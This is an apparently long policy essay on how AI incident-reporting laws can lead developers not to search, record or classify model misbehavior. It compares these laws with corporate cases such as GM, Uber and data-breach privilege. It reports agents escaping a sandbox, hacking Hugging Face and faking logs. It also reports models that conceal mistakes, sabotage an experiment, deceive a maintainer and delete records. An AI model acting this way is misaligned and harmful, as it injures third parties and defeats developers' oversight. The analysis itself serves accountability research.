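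Another part of the same statute can prevent a developer from skipping the assessment altogether. A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it handles ten matters. These include identifying critical safety incidents and assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer that breaks its own framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that fails to report an incident. A developer that commits to quarterly assessments in its framework therefore can't lawfully skip one to avoid sending the summary.

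This rule acts as a penalty for not searching. In the worked example, searching under a well-enforced duty cost the developer $0.2 million on average, so a more than 20% chance of paying the full $1 million would be enough to make it search. The Attorney General might plausibly reach that level for missing summaries, because Cal OES knows when they are due and can see that none have arrived, but nobody outside the company can see that it has left its transcripts unread.

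The weakness of these laws is that developers write their own frameworks. Delaney and colleagues point out that California and New York require companies to follow their plans but set no minimum standard for those plans. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, California's bill prescribes no particular standards for disclosure, and developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could promise to assess internal use "as appropriate" and then produce a two-page assessment.

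Precise promises are also riskier than vague ones. A developer that commits to reviewing 10% of its internal transcripts breaks the law if it reviews 8%, while a rival that commits to "suitable monitoring" and reviews 1% may not. Arnold and Llerena's perverse incentive therefore persists in another form. Although developers have less reason to skip assessments they have promised, they have more reason to promise little.

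Publishing the frameworks limits this somewhat, because customers and journalists can compare them. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so a company with a detailed framework can't quietly weaken it. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework. These checks do less to restrain a developer whose first framework is vague.

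Delaney and colleagues read the California and New York laws as requiring regular reports on internal-use risk, not just summaries of any assessments that exist. Their reading explains the three-month schedule, which would have little purpose if a developer could assess nothing. But it depends on reading the duty to send summaries together with the promises in the developer's framework, and the law lets the developer decide what to promise. Even if a court accepted their reading, developers could still decide how thorough an assessment should be. The schedule has one advantage over a rule that requires an assessment before each release. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR and similar organizations have argued that periodic reporting removes the pressure to rush an assessment before a launch.

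### How the 2026 incidents came to light

On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI identified its own agents as the source five days later. The anonymous commentator harmoniousdiscourse stresses in *The Courtesy Regime* that the victim found the breach, contained it and went public before the developer connected it to its own experiment.

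OpenAI could have investigated earlier. According to Casar's letter, OpenAI's August report acknowledged that an internal team saw the company's models communicating without authorization in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but that nobody escalated the finding. Unlike at Anthropic, where the transcripts went unread, people at OpenAI noticed the odd behavior but did not follow it up.

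People outside the developers uncovered other incidents. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of the year's incidents, describes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute deliberately gave internet access to agents built on Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The study also cites an independent laboratory's finding that, as early as March, agents had been probing public data providers for security weaknesses when ordinary ways of retrieving data failed.

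Developers found more cases through their own reviews. After reviewing unanticipated model behavior, OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Anthropic also found cases involving government sites in late September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

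The table compares the incidents for which both dates are known at least roughly.

| Incident | Happened | Found | Found by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | July 9–13 | By July 16 | The victim | harmoniousdiscourse |
| First three Claude intrusions | From April | July 24 | Anthropic's review | Anthropic |
| Fourth Claude intrusion | January | August | Anthropic, preparing for METR | Anthropic |
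| False police tip | July | Late September | Anthropic's wider review | Hoefer |

Hugging Face noticed its attacker within days, but the incidents that left evidence mainly in Anthropic's own records went unnoticed for two to seven months. The sample is tiny, and Hugging Face suffered an unusually large attack. Still, the victims Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, so even a model that breaks into someone else's network may go undetected until its developer searches for evidence.

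### What the voluntary searches show

These cases support the premise, in the argument about discovery triggers, that a great deal of misbehavior can sit in stored transcripts until someone decides to read them. They are much weaker evidence on whether a reporting duty discourages developers from reading them. OpenAI and Anthropic searched voluntarily, and no authority held that a state reporting duty applied to what they found. California's law had been in force since January 1, but it was doubtful that it covered even the Hugging Face intrusion. A developer that expected few of its findings to qualify had little reason to worry about the statute, so its decision to search in July was closer to the example with no duty than to the well-enforced one.

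Companies that reported incidents still faced consequences. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of a broader inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents. Casar sent Anthropic two letters demanding logs and answers. Arnold and Llerena warned that as long as reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. After the UK test, OpenAI said that its models took two of the 19 unsanctioned actions and that another laboratory's models took the rest. The other laboratory got no bad publicity at first because nobody knew its name, harmoniousdiscourse observed.

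Anthropic nevertheless widened its search several times after the first disclosure, which counts against the strongest version of the worry. Once it had published three intrusions, revealing a fourth probably did it less harm than revealing the first had. A developer can also earn credit for finding its own incidents. Anthropic contrasted its "proactive review" with OpenAI's case, in which the victim had raised the alarm. Casar was unimpressed, noting that the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure and that Anthropic gave no indication in its reply that its own systems would ever have caught the intrusions.

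The public record is also a poor sample of what happened. Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that it depends on which incidents are disclosed, so they don't use it to estimate how common such behavior is. In early August, harmoniousdiscourse found no comparable disclosures from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, but incidents at Google and Meta became public later. Companies may also prefer to disclose failures that make their models look powerful rather than ones that show ordinary carelessness, which would distort the record further.

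No documented case shows an AI developer declining to search because of a reporting duty. The closest case is OpenAI's failure in May to escalate a warning, which nothing connects to a legal obligation. The absence of a case is weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist, because California's duty is less than a year old, New York's has not yet begun, and a decision not to search may produce no document. Better evidence would be a company's internal messages, an employee's testimony, or a sudden drop in transcript review when a broader duty took effect.

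### Evidence from chemicals, housing and accounting

Reporting duties have a longer history in the chemical industry. The Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals since 1976, requires a manufacturer to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. For decades, the act did not routinely require manufacturers to test their chemicals, so they could choose not to acquire the information that would trigger the duty.

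Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that injury law also rewards companies for not testing their products. A person who sues a chemical maker usually has to prove that the product caused the illness, and is likely to fail without studies of its toxicity. A company that runs those studies may produce the evidence that loses it the case. Skipping them saves money and protects the company in court.

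In 1998, the EPA reviewed nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. It looked for public results from six basic kinds of test, and found no basic toxicity information for 43% of the chemicals and a full set of results for only 7%. The figures fit Wagner's argument, but without a comparison group they can't measure how much testing the duty to report prevented. Testing is expensive, companies may have held unpublished results, and the fear of lawsuits would have discouraged testing even without the duty.

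Federal rules on lead paint distinguish even more sharply between knowing about a hazard and looking for it. Since 1996, people who sell or rent out homes built before 1978 have had to disclose any lead paint they know about and hand over any existing test reports, but they don't have to test. A landlord who has never tested can truthfully state on the disclosure form that he has no knowledge of lead paint, while one who tests and finds it must tell every later tenant.

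The lead paint disclosure rules soften this incentive in two ways. A home buyer normally gets 10 days to arrange an inspection, so someone who gains from knowing about the paint can look for it. An AI developer's customers have no comparable right to inspect its transcripts. The rules also let landlords gain from good news, as the firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model do, because a rental home that a certified inspector finds free of lead paint is exempt.

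Accounting allows a more direct comparison of companies that reported a problem with companies that did not. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of public companies to assess their internal financial controls every year and disclose serious weaknesses. Unlike the chemical and lead-paint rules, it includes a duty to look. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) examines companies that had to correct published accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Some had reported the weaknesses beforehand, and others had claimed their controls were effective.

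The companies that had not reported weak controls were no more likely to be penalized than those that had. After a correction, companies that had reported weak controls were more likely to face class-action lawsuits and to lose managers and auditors. In the terms of the earlier calculation, R was larger than H. One possible reason is that managers who have reported a weakness can't later claim they were unaware of it. Earlier work by Rice and Weber had found that only a minority of companies with weak controls disclosed them before the correction.

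The comparison is observational, so the companies that reported may have had worse weaknesses, which could have led to more lawsuits and departures regardless of what they disclosed. The sample also leaves out every company that found a weakness and repaired it before its accounts went wrong, and these companies gained most from looking.

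## Keeping findings out of the record

A developer that searches its transcripts still has to decide what to write about them. Suppose a researcher reads a run in which the model switched off a monitor and then told staff the monitor was working. She can open a ticket, post in the company's chat, write a memo, or tell her manager in person. If she tells her manager in person, the transcript remains the only record.

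A written finding establishes the date of discovery. If she posts her finding on March 1 and the company reports it to California on April 20, the post shows that the report was 35 days late. Without the post, the company could date its discovery to an April meeting where managers agreed that the run qualified. Anyone who sues the company can also demand the post as evidence, and an employee who goes to a regulator can hand over a document instead of describing a conversation. Each of these raises H, the expected cost of hiding a finding in the earlier calculation.

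A company can leave less of a record of an investigation by having investigators report orally, describing findings vaguely, or putting lawyers in charge. It can also have software delete transcripts and logs after a short period, so that no one has to choose which ones to delete.

### What legal privilege covers

In American law, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with outside experts the lawyer relies on. Work-product immunity covers documents that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. Neither covers the underlying facts, so a lawyer's memo about a transcript may be privileged, but the transcript is not.

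Putting a lawyer in charge of routine work doesn't make it privileged. After the health insurer Premera Blue Cross suffered a breach in 2015, it tried to withhold technology audits from the two preceding years. The court rejected the privilege claim because the audits were normal business functions, even though lawyers had supervised them. By the same reasoning, a developer probably couldn't claim privilege over a weekly review of transcripts, but it would have a better claim over a special review that outside lawyers ordered after an incident.

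Legal privilege doesn't remove a duty to report. A company that learns of a critical safety incident from its lawyers' review has still discovered it, though privilege will make it harder for the authority to prove when the company found out.

### Data breaches

The most detailed evidence on how lawyers limit the record comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. Companies that suspect a break-in often first call a lawyer, who hires a cybersecurity firm to investigate. All 23 lawyers interviewed said they did not always encourage that firm to write a final report, and about half said their standard practice was to tell it not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases,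 because a report would have to document all the client's mistakes.

Many of the lawyers blamed recent court rulings, especially one in 2020 against the bank Capital One. A breach the year before had exposed the data of 100 million customers. The day after discovering it, Capital One hired a law firm, and together they hired the security company Mandiant to investigate under the law firm's direction. Mandiant wrote a report describing the timeline, the controls that had failed and the repairs needed. When customers sued, a federal court ordered Capital One to give them the report because the bank would have needed much the same report even without a lawsuit. The court noted that Capital One had a contract with Mandiant before the breach, and that technical staff and managers had received the report.

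In response to the ruling, lawyers now prefer investigators who have never worked for the client, and they let fewer employees see the findings. Many also stopped asking for written reports. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of cases produced a written report before the ruling and fewer than 25% did afterwards.

When investigators do write a report, lawyers edit it. One lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable. Several lawyers kept security recommendations out of reports, because a client that adopted only three of nine recommendations would look negligent if one of the other six would have stopped the next attack.

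According to the investigators, clients learned less without a written report. One said he could not read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block, and that the person he briefed might soon leave the company. IT managers also lost a document they could have used to ask for money. Lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the client's security had been good, so the worst failures were the least likely to be written up.

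The lawyers were less worried. Many thought oral briefings were enough, and some dismissed investigators' recommendations as boilerplate meant to sell further services. But one lawyer who put recommendations in writing said a judge would see leaving them out as an effort to hide information from the people suing.

Schwarcz and colleagues also asked about security tests done before a breach, which courts rarely treat as privileged. Some lawyers toned down harsh assessments or kept them in draft. But most interviewees thought that fear of lawsuits seldom stopped companies from testing, because preventing a breach mattered far more than avoiding a damaging document. In cybersecurity, this fear seems to have changed what companies wrote more than whether they tested. An AI developer may have less to gain from testing its models for deception, since a deceptive model may not harm the company soon.

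The study acknowledges that interviews of this kind can't show how common a practice is or prove what caused it. The interviewers took notes instead of recording, because recording made people uncomfortable, and later sent every participant a summary to check. They did not interview companies' general counsel.

The pressure has probably grown since. *Privilege Under Pressure*, a February 2025 analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a sharp rise in data breach lawsuits since 2020 and more challenges to privilege over forensic reports. According to Dissent (2025), in a post of the same title on DataBreaches.Net, the analysis advises assuming that privilege will not protect communications with a forensic firm.

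### General Motors

General Motors (GM) had a reporting duty much like California's. A carmaker must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of learning of a defect and deciding in good faith that it relates to safety. The deadline therefore depends on what the company has concluded about its product.

In February 2014 GM told NHTSA that the ignition switch in some Chevrolet and Pontiac cars could slip out of the "run" position, cutting power and sometimes preventing the airbags from inflating. The recall grew to about 2.2 million vehicles in the United States. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) links the switches to 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

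GM had known of the fault for years when it hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long to act. Valukas (2014), *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, describes a notice GM sent to dealers in February 2005 that mentioned the car could "stall". CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that a draft of a later service bulletin also used the word, but GM removed it from the version it sent to dealers and NHTSA that December. It also reports Valukas's finding that GM employees had a practice of avoiding words that might bring more scrutiny from regulators.

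GM taught a version of this practice. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), the regulator's settlement with the company, attaches slides from a January 2008 training session for engineers who designed vehicle interiors. One slide lists more than 60 words and phrases to avoid in reports and presentations. Some, such as "rolling sarcophagus" and "Kevorkianesque", don't belong in an engineering report, but the list also includes "defect", "dangerous", "failure", "problem", "safety" and "serious". The next slide suggests replacements, such as "issue" for "problem" and "does not perform to design" for "defect".

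Parts of the training were sound. GM told engineers to stick to facts and to follow up on every product risk until someone had dealt with it. It suggested replacing "failed" with a measurement, such as "broke and separated 10 mm", which is more useful to an engineer. Other parts were plainly about lawsuits. One slide quoted a DaimlerChrysler memo that lawyers had used against that company at trial. The memo discussed whether to do a survey the regulator wanted, and warned that the results could lend "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". The same presentation gave "Dangerous... almost caused accident" as an example of an unhelpful comment from someone test-driving a company car.

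Employees can fail to keep records even when their company never tells them not to. Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* recounts Valukas's finding that a number of GM employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. His team found no order against taking notes and called the belief an urban myth.

In the order, GM admitted that it had failed to notify NHTSA in time and agreed to pay $35 million, then the maximum for a related series of violations. It also had to retrain its staff and disavow statements like those in the slides. Most of the order's requirements lasted three years, but NHTSA made this requirement permanent. NHTSA also criticized GM for discouraging the use of words that engineers need when it announced the settlement.

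The case shows that a large company whose reporting duty began on discovery taught its engineers to avoid the words on which that duty depended. It does not prove that avoiding those words delayed the recall. The training took place more than two years after GM dropped "stall" from the bulletin, and its audience worked on interior trim. The penalty was for late notice, and NHTSA did not have to show why the notice was late.

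Every page of the Valukas report is marked privileged. It became public anyway, because a company can give up privilege and the consent order required GM to send NHTSA a complete copy. A regulator with enough leverage can therefore obtain an internal report that a court might have let the company withhold.

### Meta

In September 2025, The Washington Post reported that two current and two former Meta employees had given Congress internal documents about the company's virtual reality products. They alleged that Meta had tightened its rules on sensitive research, including research on children, about six weeks after former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal studies in 2021. Under the new rules, researchers could reduce risk by bringing in lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would cover their communications, or by writing about findings more vaguely and avoiding terms such as "illegal"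 and "not compliant".

One former researcher, Jason Sattizahn, said his manager made him delete a recording of an interview in which a teenager said that strangers in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under 10.

Meta denied suppressing research. It said that the employees had combined a few examples to fit a false narrative. It also said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in the division that makes its virtual reality products on social issues, including young people's safety. On deletion, it said that privacy rules require companies to erase information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

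Meta's reply about the number of studies it approved doesn't settle the matter, since a company can approve many studies and still soften their conclusions. Its reply about privacy is stronger. A rule that protects children's privacy could require a company to delete a recording that shows a child in danger, and an outsider who learns only of the deletion can't tell whether the company meant to protect privacy or avoid keeping evidence. The timing also matters because, if the employees are right, Meta responded to one leak by leaving less material that could be leaked later.

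### What a transcript preserves

Some developers store the reasoning an agent writes before it acts, along with what it read, wrote and did. A transcript can reveal deception because it records both what the agent did and what it told people. The monitor's flags and the reviewers' decisions show when the developer could have known about the misbehavior.

The developer decides how long to keep records such as transcripts. California requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the full version for five years, but sets no period for keeping transcripts.

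If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 60 days, it would have lost its transcripts of two 2026 incidents before learning of either. It learned of the false police tip after 72 days, and of the January intrusion after more than six months. The police would still have had the tip, which was filed as spam, but it might have been difficult to trace to a model under test.

Running the test again may not recover the evidence. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different behavior. If a model misbehaves in one run in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 new runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. By then, the web pages may have changed and the developer may have retired that version of the model. The other agents in the exercise may also behave differently in the new runs. Even a successful repeat shows only that the model can misbehave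 in this way, not what happened in the original run or whether an employee saw it.

GM's ignition switches stayed in customers' cars, where crash investigators and opposing experts could remove and test them regardless of what GM had written down. But when an AI model deceives its developer in an internal test, outsiders have nothing comparable to examine.

Existing law gives some protection, since American courts can punish a company that destroys evidence once it should expect a lawsuit. A company that claims work-product immunity must show that it expected one, so it can hardly claim the immunity and go on deleting the related transcripts. But routine deletion before anyone expects a lawsuit is usually lawful, so a developer that wants to keep fewer records has reason to set its deletion schedule early.

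### Lawsuits and written accounts of AI failures

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that lawsuits already discourage companies from writing about what goes wrong with AI. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems, and had hoped that companies would keep and share similar records, but eight years on, few do. He argues that this is because injury plaintiffs must prove harm, and an incident catalog is the company's own written list of harms. He expects the risk to grow, citing a March 2026 jury verdict that found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar cases still pending.

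McGregor bases his argument on his experience and on how liability law works. He names no developer that dropped an incident log for fear of being sued, and companies have other reasons to keep failures private, such as competition and embarrassment. He acknowledges that many companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes.

He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This would get problems fixed, but it would do little to help an authority establish what a developer knew and when, because a new engineering requirement need not mention the incident that prompted it.

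Insurers could give companies a reason to put their findings in writing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major AI claim. A company that refused to write one would risk its payout. Cyber insurers have often gone without such reports because lawyers refuse to share written findings with them for fear of losing legal privilege.

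### Rules on what to keep

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI policy research organization GovAI, recommends that lawmakers specify what data frontier developers must preserve. A fixed list would leave developers less room to decide afterwards which records mattered.

Such a list might resemble the one in SAFE, a proposed voluntary industry framework for reporting incidents that involve AI agents, which more than 120 organizations back. According to TinyFish (2026), its nine categories of evidence include prompts, execution traces, tool calls, the agent's identity and permissions, and the moments when a human approved an action. As of August, the proposal was still open for comment.

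SAFE requires evidence to be preserved after a reportable event, but that would not have saved transcripts of incidents that nobody had yet noticed. To cover those, a rule would need to set a minimum storage period that starts when the run ends, whether or not anyone has found a problem. A year would have been long enough for the 2026 cases.

Storage is cheap enough for developers to keep transcripts. Anthropic's widest search covered 481 million of them. At a megabyte each, a generous estimate for plain text, they would fill 481 terabytes and cost less than $10,000 a month to store at a typical cloud price of about $20 per terabyte a month. Copies of the virtual machines in which agents work would take far more space, so a rule might require keeping those only for runs that a monitor has flagged. Securing the archive and searching it for a lawsuit would probably cost more than storing it.

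User privacy is a more serious objection. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their legal troubles, and a long-lived archive of those conversations would be a target for thieves and for lawyers in unrelated cases. But the evidence at issue here comes mostly from tests, training and the developer's own use of its models, and those records contain far less about the public. A preservation rule limited to them would avoid most of the conflict with privacy. It would not cover misbehavior toward customers, although customers can keep their own copies.

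Lawyers would add, with some reason, that a company needs to be able to speak frankly with them. Whether a deception "materially increased" catastrophic risk is a hard legal question, and a developer will get worse advice if its staff are afraid to describe what they saw. A duty to keep transcripts would not interfere with those conversations, because the transcripts were never privileged. Schwarcz and colleagues would go further and make incident-response material confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, while requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Investigators could then write candidly without working through a law firm. A 2022 federal law already provides that operators of critical infrastructure do not forfeit privilege by reporting a cyber incident to the federal government.

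A developer could still respond to a storage rule by recording less, for example by not saving a model's written reasoning or by logging only the final result of an internal task. Regulators would therefore also have to specify what to record and update those requirements as agents change. A developer might reasonably object that regulators were designing its software.

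## Describing findings so that they fall outside the duty

A developer can record misbehavior and still avoid reporting it by relabeling it, which means describing it in terms that fall outside the reporting duty. Suppose a company keeps the transcript of a run in which the model switched off a monitor and told staff the monitor was working. The company can still file nothing if it concludes that the model was confused about the monitor's status. Relabeling is safer for the company than hiding the finding because it has an explanation ready if the transcript comes out.

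In the earlier calculation, relabeling is a third option beside reporting and hiding. Its expected cost is the chance that an outsider rejects the description, multiplied by the loss that follows. In the well-enforced case, reporting cost $10 million and hiding cost $20 million. If relabeling carries a 5% chance of losing $20 million, it costs $1 million. A search is then worth 0.08 × $19 million = $1.52 million, so the developer searches, fixes any misbehavior it finds and relabels the finding. The authority receives no report, but the public still benefits from the fix. If lawmakers make relabeling impossible and reporting still costs $10 million, the developer again chooses not to search.

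### Four conditions and four ways out

An event falls in California's deception category only if it meets all four conditions, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. Suppose the developer's lawyer thinks that each condition is 80% likely to be met and that the four are independent. The chance that all four are met is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The lawyer could honestly advise that the company probably doesn't have to report the event, even though the event probably meets each condition taken alone.

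For the duty to apply, the model must have used deceptive techniques. Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is hard to define, especially if it depends on what an AI agent intended. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, instances of the model left themselves written instructions to conceal mistakes. In one note, an instance proposed to "be transparent only if asked", according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. OpenAI hypothesizes that deceptive answers had earned higher rewards in training. A developer could call this deception or a grading fault, and both descriptions could be accurate.

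The deception must also target the developer and serve to subvert its controls or monitoring. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, one agent invented several identities to persuade a real software maintainer to approve its code and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Because it set out to fool the maintainer rather than the developer, a developer could treat the episode as a different kind of misconduct.

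The exclusion for tests designed to elicit the behavior suits constructed scenarios. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe one in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro planted worthless data so that an experiment it had objected to would appear to succeed. It did so covertly in 11 of 20 runs. But the exclusion depends on a test's purpose, and the developer writes the description of the test. A company could describe its ordinary tests as probing for "unexpected behavior of any kind" and claim the exclusion for anything they found.

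The last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, requires a comparison with some earlier level of risk. A developer that has seen similar behavior before can argue that another instance adds little risk. Anthropic wrote in September that its models' intrusions were more severe than anything it had previously reported, but were not a new kind of failure. Under California's wording, a lawyer could cite the greater severity to argue for a report, or cite the lack of a new kind of failure to argue against one.

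### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test used an internal software repository as a message board, reached the internet through a flaw in the repository, and broke into Hugging Face's servers. About 1,200 agents found the board and about 700 joined the attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local, reports that METR also found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

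On one reading of the statute, OpenAI had to report this. The agents deceived OpenAI's staff by faking logs that the staff relied on, and they defeated a control when they left their isolated environment. The test measured hacking skill, and OpenAI had not designed it to elicit faked logs or an attack on a real company. The statute's list of catastrophic events includes cyberattacks conducted without meaningful human oversight. These agents carried one out by chaining previously unknown vulnerabilities to gain administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers.

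On the other reading, the agents used every available means to solve their assigned task. Arnold and Llerena thought this plausible in July, when no public evidence showed that the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's later finding weakens this argument but doesn't rule it out. Lemieux and Abouzeid found that agents tested faked tool calls in about 7% of transcripts, and a developer could argue that these agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, not the company's monitoring. Nobody was injured, and the known financial harm was limited. Arnold and Llerena considered the catastrophic-risk condition the hardest to satisfy because the intrusion fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

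The investigators also disagree about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the test's answers. METR found that most joined out of curiosity about the scorer, which they hoped to trick. OpenAI reported that most already had the correct answer but believed the scorer also required a particular method. Lemieux and Abouzeid rate the evidence for the agents' actions as strong, but the evidence for any explanation as only medium. Whether an incident falls within California's deception category depends partly on the explanation, because the deception must serve to subvert controls.

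California's emergency office took the second reading. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In the quoted remarks, neither said which condition the hack failed to meet. Snow testified about two weeks before METR's report made the faked logs public. The case for reporting is now stronger, though the hack might still not meet the catastrophic-risk condition.

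KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gave a broader reason for the same result, saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself. If developers adopted KQED's reading, almost nothing a model did during testing would be reportable, and most of the 2026 incidents happened during testing.

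OpenAI published an account of the intrusion without waiting for a ruling, so it did not use the ambiguity to keep the intrusion quiet. The dispute over classification is therefore honest, but a less forthcoming company could make the same arguments in private. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

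### Anthropic's description of its own incidents

On July 30, Anthropic described its first three intrusions as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic thus placed the fault mainly in the test setup rather than in the model's conduct.

Anthropic had a reasonable case. A configuration error had made Anthropic's instructions about internet access false, and the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models did not have to break out of anything. None of them pursued a goal beyond the exercise, and the newest of the three stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic also acknowledged that the two kinds of failure were not perfectly distinct.

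The weakness was that Anthropic took the models' written reasoning as evidence of what they believed. Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because its computer showed a date in 2026.

Anthropic later reran the model from points within that transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

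By August 31, Anthropic was describing the incidents as a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. In September it concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own account. It kept the operational explanation as well, maintaining that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents.

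The revision probably did not create a reporting duty in California, because Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight. But under a law that required reports of "alignment failures", the July description would have placed the incidents outside the reporting duty for about six weeks, nearly three times California's 15-day deadline.

Legislators heard the earlier version at the August 10 hearing, where Anthropic's Kyla Guru testified that a test environment "had been connected to the Internet by mistake" and that the models believed they were still inside the exercise, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). She added that no customer data was affected. Anthropic's September assessment states that one model downloaded a victim's user data in bulk and deleted records. Guru may have meant Anthropic's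 own customers, whose data the test systems could not reach, but a listener could easily have thought she also meant the victims' customers.

Anthropic's conduct otherwise suggests good faith. It published the facts along with its description of them, released the Mythos 5 transcript, and revised its account to its own disadvantage. But its first, hurried judgment favored the company, as one would expect even of honest people when their classification of an event affects their employer.

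### Uber, injury logs and self-driving cars

In November 2016, two hackers told Uber that they had taken data on about 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's license numbers. State breach laws generally required Uber to notify the people affected. Instead, under its security chief, Joe Sullivan, the company paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty program, which rewards outside researchers for reporting security flaws and normally paid no more than $10,000. The hackers also signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The payment and the agreements made the theft look like a security test.

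The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier Uber breach, and Sullivan had testified to it 10 days before the hackers wrote. Uber's new management disclosed the theft a year later and in 2018 paid $148 million to settle with the states. In 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and of concealing a felony. He received three years' probation. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the agreements had authorized the hackers' access after the fact, but the court rejected that argument in 2025.

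Uber called its payment a bug bounty, a label that depended on a false statement it required in return. In an honest disagreement, such as the one over Hugging Face, both sides can agree on the facts and differ over what to call them. Outsiders can look for signs of bad faith by comparing a company's conduct with its ordinary practice. Uber paid ten times its usual maximum, and it would have had no reason to do that or to require a false statement for a real bug bounty.

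Workplace injury records show relabeling on a much larger scale. American employers must log an injury that needs medical treatment, but not one that needs only first aid. Closing a cut with adhesive strips counts as first aid, while stitches count as medical treatment, so an employer can keep a cut off the log by influencing how a nurse closes it.

The U.S. Government Accountability Office surveyed occupational health practitioners for a 2009 report. About 53% had felt pressure from company officials to play down injuries or illnesses. More than a third said that officials or workers had asked them to give inadequate treatment so that an injury would not have to be recorded. The survey did not measure how many injuries went unrecorded.

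Walter Cardin, a safety manager for the construction contractor Shaw, worked on nuclear plants owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority. Prosecutors presented evidence that he had failed to properly record more than 80 injuries, including broken bones and torn ligaments. Shaw had collected over $2.5 million in safety bonuses based on the false injury rates. A court sentenced Cardin to six and a half years in prison in 2013.

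Companies can also produce very different figures without lying. Under rules California adopted in 2014, companies testing self-driving cars had to report "disengagements" each year, meaning occasions when the technology failed or when safe operation required the test driver to take over. Each company decided when safety had required a takeover.

For 2018, Waymo reported about one disengagement per 11,000 miles. Apple, which counted nearly every handover, reported almost one per mile. In the same filing, Apple gave a narrower count for a later period: 28 "important" disengagements in about 56,000 miles, or one per 2,000 miles. Apple's cars may have improved, but a change of that size came largely from the definition. Apple explained its new method, so readers could see why the figures differed, whereas a company that had used the narrow definition from the start would just have looked safer.

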